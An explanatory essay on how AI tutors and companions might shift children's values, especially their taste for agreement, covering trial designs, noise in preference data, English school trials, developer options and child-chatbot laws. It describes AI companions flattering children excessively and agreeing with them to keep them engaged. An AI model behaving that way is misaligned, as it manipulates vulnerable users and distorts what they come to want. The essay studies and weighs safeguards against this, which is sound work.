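Suppose a school system has two AI tutors that teach equally well but differ in manner. Researchers give each tutor the same 100 scripted disputes, in which a pupil defends a debatable opinion about a story or a quarrel with a friend. One tutor sides with the pupil in 60 disputes and the other in 40. The researchers then assign pupils to the tutors at random. A year later they ask the pupils to choose between advisers who agree with them and advisers who don't. Pupils of the more agreeable tutor choose agreement 53 times in 100, and pupils of the other tutor 50 times. The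 estimated sensitivity, or how far pupils move for each point of difference between the tutors, is

$$\hat\varepsilon=\frac{53-50}{60-40}=0.15$$

At that sensitivity, the retraining loop would hardly matter. With an overshoot of 2 points, people who originally wanted 40 points of agreement would settle at 40.4. But the estimate covers only one year. If each further year closed another 15% of the distance between pupils and tutor, nine years would close 77% of it, and people would settle at 46.6. The total would be smaller if the effect wore off between school years, and a one-year trial can't show whether it accumulates or fades.

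The estimate also misses the effects of anything the two tutors have in common. If both are endlessly patient, and both make pupils equally less patient with people, the difference between the groups will be zero. Detecting that change would require a third group with no AI tutor. Pupils' other use of AI also affects the estimate. If pupils in both groups had half their AI conversations with the same chatbot at home, the groups' overall exposure would differ by only 10 points, and the sensitivity would be 0.30.

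If pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the trial needs about 700 pupils per tutor for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Classmates influence one another, so it would be better to assign whole schools to each tutor, though this requires more pupils. With 30 pupils from each school and a correlation of 0.05 between scores within a school, the trial needs about 57 schools per tutor. Even then, the result would be consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.25.

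Ethics committees would probably reject a trial of an AI tutor designed to spoil children. Researchers could instead compare tutoring styles that teachers already consider acceptable, though a smaller difference between tutors would require a larger trial.

### Rollouts, age limits and surveys

When a government introduces AI tutors in stages, it can draw lots to decide which schools go first. If the keenest schools went first instead, their pupils might already differ from the rest. Researchers can compare pupils who have a tutor with pupils who are still waiting, as the study of Chinese textbooks compared provinces. The comparison weakens once every school has the tutor, because researchers can compare only longer use with shorter use.

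Age limits can provide a natural experiment, since children born just before and just after a cut-off date are otherwise much alike. The minimum age of 13 on popular chatbots is a poor candidate because many younger children ignore it. A new Californian law is more promising. From July 2027, companies will have to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from flattering under-18s excessively. A Californian who turns 18 in June 2027 will never have had this protection, while one who turns 18 a year later will have had it for about a year. Researchers could compare the difference between these two groups with the difference between the same age groups in a state without such a law. This comparison would not work if companies applied California's rules everywhere.

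The cheapest option is to survey 18-year-olds every few years, asking the same questions each time and recording how much they used AI as children. The first round is urgent because people who turn 18 in 2026 were about 14 when ChatGPT appeared, and later groups will have met chatbots at younger ages. Surveys can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed over the same years, but they would show whether the answers had changed.

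### Lasting change or unstable answers?

People also give different answers, for no lasting reason, when asked the same question again. The kidney study that Keswani and colleagues published in November 2025 shows how much this matters. Of the 1,410 people who began the study, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. In each session, participants made 60 choices between patients who could differ in eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session.

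People changed their answers to these repeated pairs more often when the features were more evenly divided between the two patients. The researchers also fitted a decision rule to each person's choices in each session and checked whether the rule changed. They split the participants at the median on both measures and found 147 people whose answers and rules were both relatively stable and 153 for whom both were relatively unstable. AI models trained on an individual's choices made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for the unstable group. In three of four tests, predictions for this group also got worse over time.

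In a study by Keswani and colleagues, some participants came to rely on fewer features in later sessions. They might have been tired, or they might have worked out what they really thought. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can rarely tell which from choices alone, and they recommend also asking people for their reasons. The study covered only days, so it can't show how much moral judgements change over a childhood.

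Asking each question twice in a sitting, as they did, offers a way to estimate the noise. A pupil who contradicts herself within half an hour has probably not changed her values. Suppose 12% of repeated answers disagree within a sitting, and 20% disagree between sittings a year apart. If a share $c$ of pupils have really changed their preference between two options, then

$$0.12\,(1-c)+0.88\,c=0.20$$

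and $c$ is about 0.11. So roughly one pupil in nine has changed, although one answer in five has. This assumes that all pupils are equally inconsistent, which the kidney study suggests is false, so researchers would need to estimate the noise separately for easy and hard questions.

Noise is less of a problem in the two-tutor experiment because it affects both groups. It would shrink a true difference of 3 points to about 2.6, but would not create a difference where there was none. To find out whether the difference lasts, researchers would have to question the pupils again after they stopped using the tutors.

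### Studies under way in England

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds research in English schools, has committed up to £2.5 million to studying how generative AI affects learning, according to EEF's *New landmark programme of research to investigate the impact of Generative AI* (2026). On 27 November 2026 the EEF announced three randomised trials for the spring and summer of 2027:

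| Research team | Pupils and subject | Comparison | When pupils take the test | Schools sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verian | Year 9 maths (ages 13 to 14) | Gemini's guided mode or usual homework support | After a six-week trial | Up to 51 |
| Behavioural Insights Team | Year 10 science (ages 14 to 15) | Guided AI, standard AI or no AI | One to two weeks after revising | Up to 63 |
| University of Leeds and partners | Year 9 biology | With or without AI tools | About three weeks later | Up to 20 |

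All three trials test learning, and none of their announced outcomes concerns values. In its invitation to researchers, *The impact of Generative AI (GenAI) on learning and cognition* (2026), EEF asks for outcomes such as knowledge and problem solving, and allows motivation and resilience as additional ones. It limits the research to ages 13 to 15 and discourages proposals about AI tutors, which it studies elsewhere. It also requires researchers to record pupils' earlier experience of AI. Researchers could easily add a few questions about what pupils want from an adviser. But if six weeks of homework had no effect on the answers, this would be only weak evidence about the effects of nine years with an AI companion.

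EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* describes a trial in which 464 teachers in 108 schools were either encouraged to use an AI planning tool called Aila or required to avoid it. Use of Aila declined over the ten weeks, and the comparison group could use other AI tools. Similar problems in a trial of AI tutors would make the tutors' influence look smaller than it would be with regular use.

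England's government also plans to put AI tutors into schools. In January 2026 it promised them by the end of 2027 (*450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*). In April it offered up to eight companies £300,000 each to develop tools for Years 9 and 10 (*Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, 2026). Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) reported six winners in June, but the government's own page, *AI Classroom Tutors*, gives the number as eight.

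The programme plans to measure effects on learning through trials in schools. The companies will also report on their own tools' impact, but there is reason to be cautious about those reports. A government-funded pilot found most companies' claims about educational technology impossible to substantiate, according to *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026). Having several tutors for the same age group would be close to ideal for the two-tutor experiment, but the government would have to assign them to schools at random, score how each one responds to pupils who disagree with it, and ask pupils about more than their lessons.

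### What developers could do

AI companies could look for the same influence in the people who rate their models. They would first record each rater's year of birth, the age at which they began using AI regularly and the kind of product they used. A short questionnaire would be easy to run, but it would collect personal information, and a 25-year-old may not remember how much she talked to a chatbot at nine. Some people would also object that a company could use these records to discount young raters' opinions. The company could reduce that risk by using the records only to detect differences and by publishing any decision to weight raters unequally.

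With those records, a company could train separate reward models on the ratings of different cohorts and compare the results, provided everyone rated the same answers. Suppose 60% of older raters prefer an answer that agrees with them, compared with 64% of raters who grew up with AI. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 2,300 independent comparisons from each group. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per comparison, that would cost at least $4,600 in total, which is trivial for a large laboratory. The real cost would be higher, because ratings from the same person are not independent and the company would have to recruit many people.

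A difference between cohorts could reflect age instead of AI, so the company should repeat the comparison when the younger raters are older. It should also check how consistent each cohort's answers are, because careless answers can make a preference look weaker than it is. If 80 in 100 people in a cohort prefer agreement, but a fifth of the cohort's answers are no better than coin tosses, only 74 in 100 answers will favor agreement.

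Companies could also keep some evaluations that don't depend on anyone's approval. The English trials do this by testing what pupils can do without AI. A test for a companion might measure whether a child can later settle a disagreement with a classmate, as judged by an observer who doesn't know which companion she used. Such tests take months, while a rating takes seconds, so a company that waited for the results would release models more slowly than its rivals. Somebody would also have to decide which outcomes count, which is harder to justify for contested values than for skills that nearly every parent wants a child to have.

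The most direct way to limit the influence would be to stop training children's products on engagement, such as time spent or the chance that a child returns. This would reduce the company's revenue and could make educational products worse, because pupils can't learn from a tutor they won't open, and many barely use the tutors they have. A company could monitor usage and fix what puts children off, while keeping the usage data out of the training objective. However, managers who see the data may still choose whichever version keeps the most users.

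### What rules apply to developers?

Some developers have published principles that limit how their models may influence users. OpenAI's Model Spec includes safeguards for users under 18, and it also tells models not to steer users to serve the model's own agenda. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 asks Claude not to manipulate people, and to consider whether they would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on it. Anthropic requires users of its own app to be adults, but other companies can build products for minors on Claude. These principles would rule out a companion that set out to convert children. They fit Mira's case less well, because her companion had no agenda, and its influence may have changed what she would endorse on reflection.

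The laws in force on 5 December 2026 deal mainly with safety. California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), it requires protocols for suicide and self-harm. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content. A New York law, in force since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users that the chatbot is not human.

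In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires some AI services to protect children from harmful content, such as encouragement of self-harm. The European Union's AI Act addresses influence more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that exploits people's age-related vulnerabilities to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A gradual change in what a child expects from friends would be hard to fit under that ban.

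California's next law goes much further. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties begin on 1 July. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from:

- using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with a child
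- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support
- claiming to understand a child because of a special relationship
- discouraging a child from taking breaks

By default, the chatbot must also forget earlier conversations and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, although the law makes some allowance for memory from age 16.

These rules would have restrained Mira's companion, though perhaps less than they seem to. Constantly telling her that her drawings are good might count as excessive praise. Telling her that her friend was in the wrong is agreement, which the law doesn't mention. Before releasing a new chatbot, companies must assess only the risks of physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination, so they don't have to assess whether it could change a child's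 values.

New York adopted its own law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, effective 1 January 2027. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that the law bans 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm. *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says that it also protects users whose age the company has not checked, and that the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The law covers general chatbots as well as companions, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as customer service.

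England's Department for Education has the most detailed expectations of school products. Its standards, *Generative AI* (2026), are guidance, not law, but companies in the tutoring programme must meet them. Products should not flatter pupils, pressure them to conform or prolong use to increase engagement. They should avoid phrases such as "I think", which make them sound like a person, and withhold full solutions until a pupil has made a genuine attempt. Developers should also publish a child-development impact plan with outcome measures and review dates. The standards allow this plan to cover values but don't require it, so the plan is the easiest place to add a measurement like the sensitivity estimate.

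Rules about data only partly limit the childhood loop. The English programme bars companies from training AI on pupils' work without parental permission, and Adam's Law restricts what companies may do with children's personal information. These rules can keep a child's words out of the next model, but they don't affect the ratings she gives as an adult.

### Who would decide what is neutral?

A law could go further and limit how AI influences children's values. The strongest objection is that somebody would have to define neutral influence, and whoever did so would gain power over what children learn. A tutor that presents two sides of a moral dispute as equally reasonable has already taken a position on it. A government could also call its own values neutral. The Chinese textbook reform aimed to change students' views, and a state that controlled AI tutors could try the same with lessons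 adapted to each pupil.

Even a well-meant standard can bypass public debate. Downes summarises the education researcher Ben Williamson's criticism of the English programme in *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools* (2026). Williamson argues that planning a single national standard for AI tutoring conflicts with the view that AI is contested and needs wider democratic deliberation. The government is developing its benchmarks with hundreds of teachers, which adds expertise but does not settle political disagreements among parents.

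One way to limit the influence is to offer several kinds of tutor instead of a single neutral one. Suppose pupils would otherwise want 40 points of agreement, schools choose among tutors that range from 30 to 70, and the sensitivity is 0.15, meaning that pupils move 15% of the way toward their tutor's level in a year. After a year, pupils of the frankest tutor would be at 38.5 and pupils of the most agreeable one at 44.5, so some variety among pupils would remain. But if the average tutor were at 50, the average pupil would still move to 41.5, because competition among tutors does not correct a bias that most of them share.

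Another reply is to let parents choose the companion. In the interviews by Yu and colleagues, parents and psychologists suggested cards describing a companion's values and likely behaviour, along with monitoring that reflected each family's values. A regulator would then only have to check that the cards were accurate. But parents could choose a companion that only repeats their own opinions. The psychologists favoured alerting adults only in a crisis, whereas parents wanted to know about sensitive topics more generally. A teenager who is questioning her family's religion has good reason to prefer the psychologists' rule.

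Banning AI companions for children would avoid the question of neutrality, but it would also remove whatever good the companions do. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, AB 1064, partly for this reason. In the veto message, which the California Legislature quotes in a later analysis, the governor argued that keeping young people away from AI altogether can't prepare them for a world where AI is everywhere.

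A more modest law could require companies to measure and publish how much their products change children's preferences, without declaring any preference correct. Somebody would still have to choose the survey questions, and a company might prefer ones on which its product had no effect. Regulators could let schools, parents' groups and religious organisations add their own, since extra questions cost little once a trial is running. Parents might still disagree about whether children should want a tutor to agree with them more, but they could at least see how much a particular tutor had changed what its pupils wanted.
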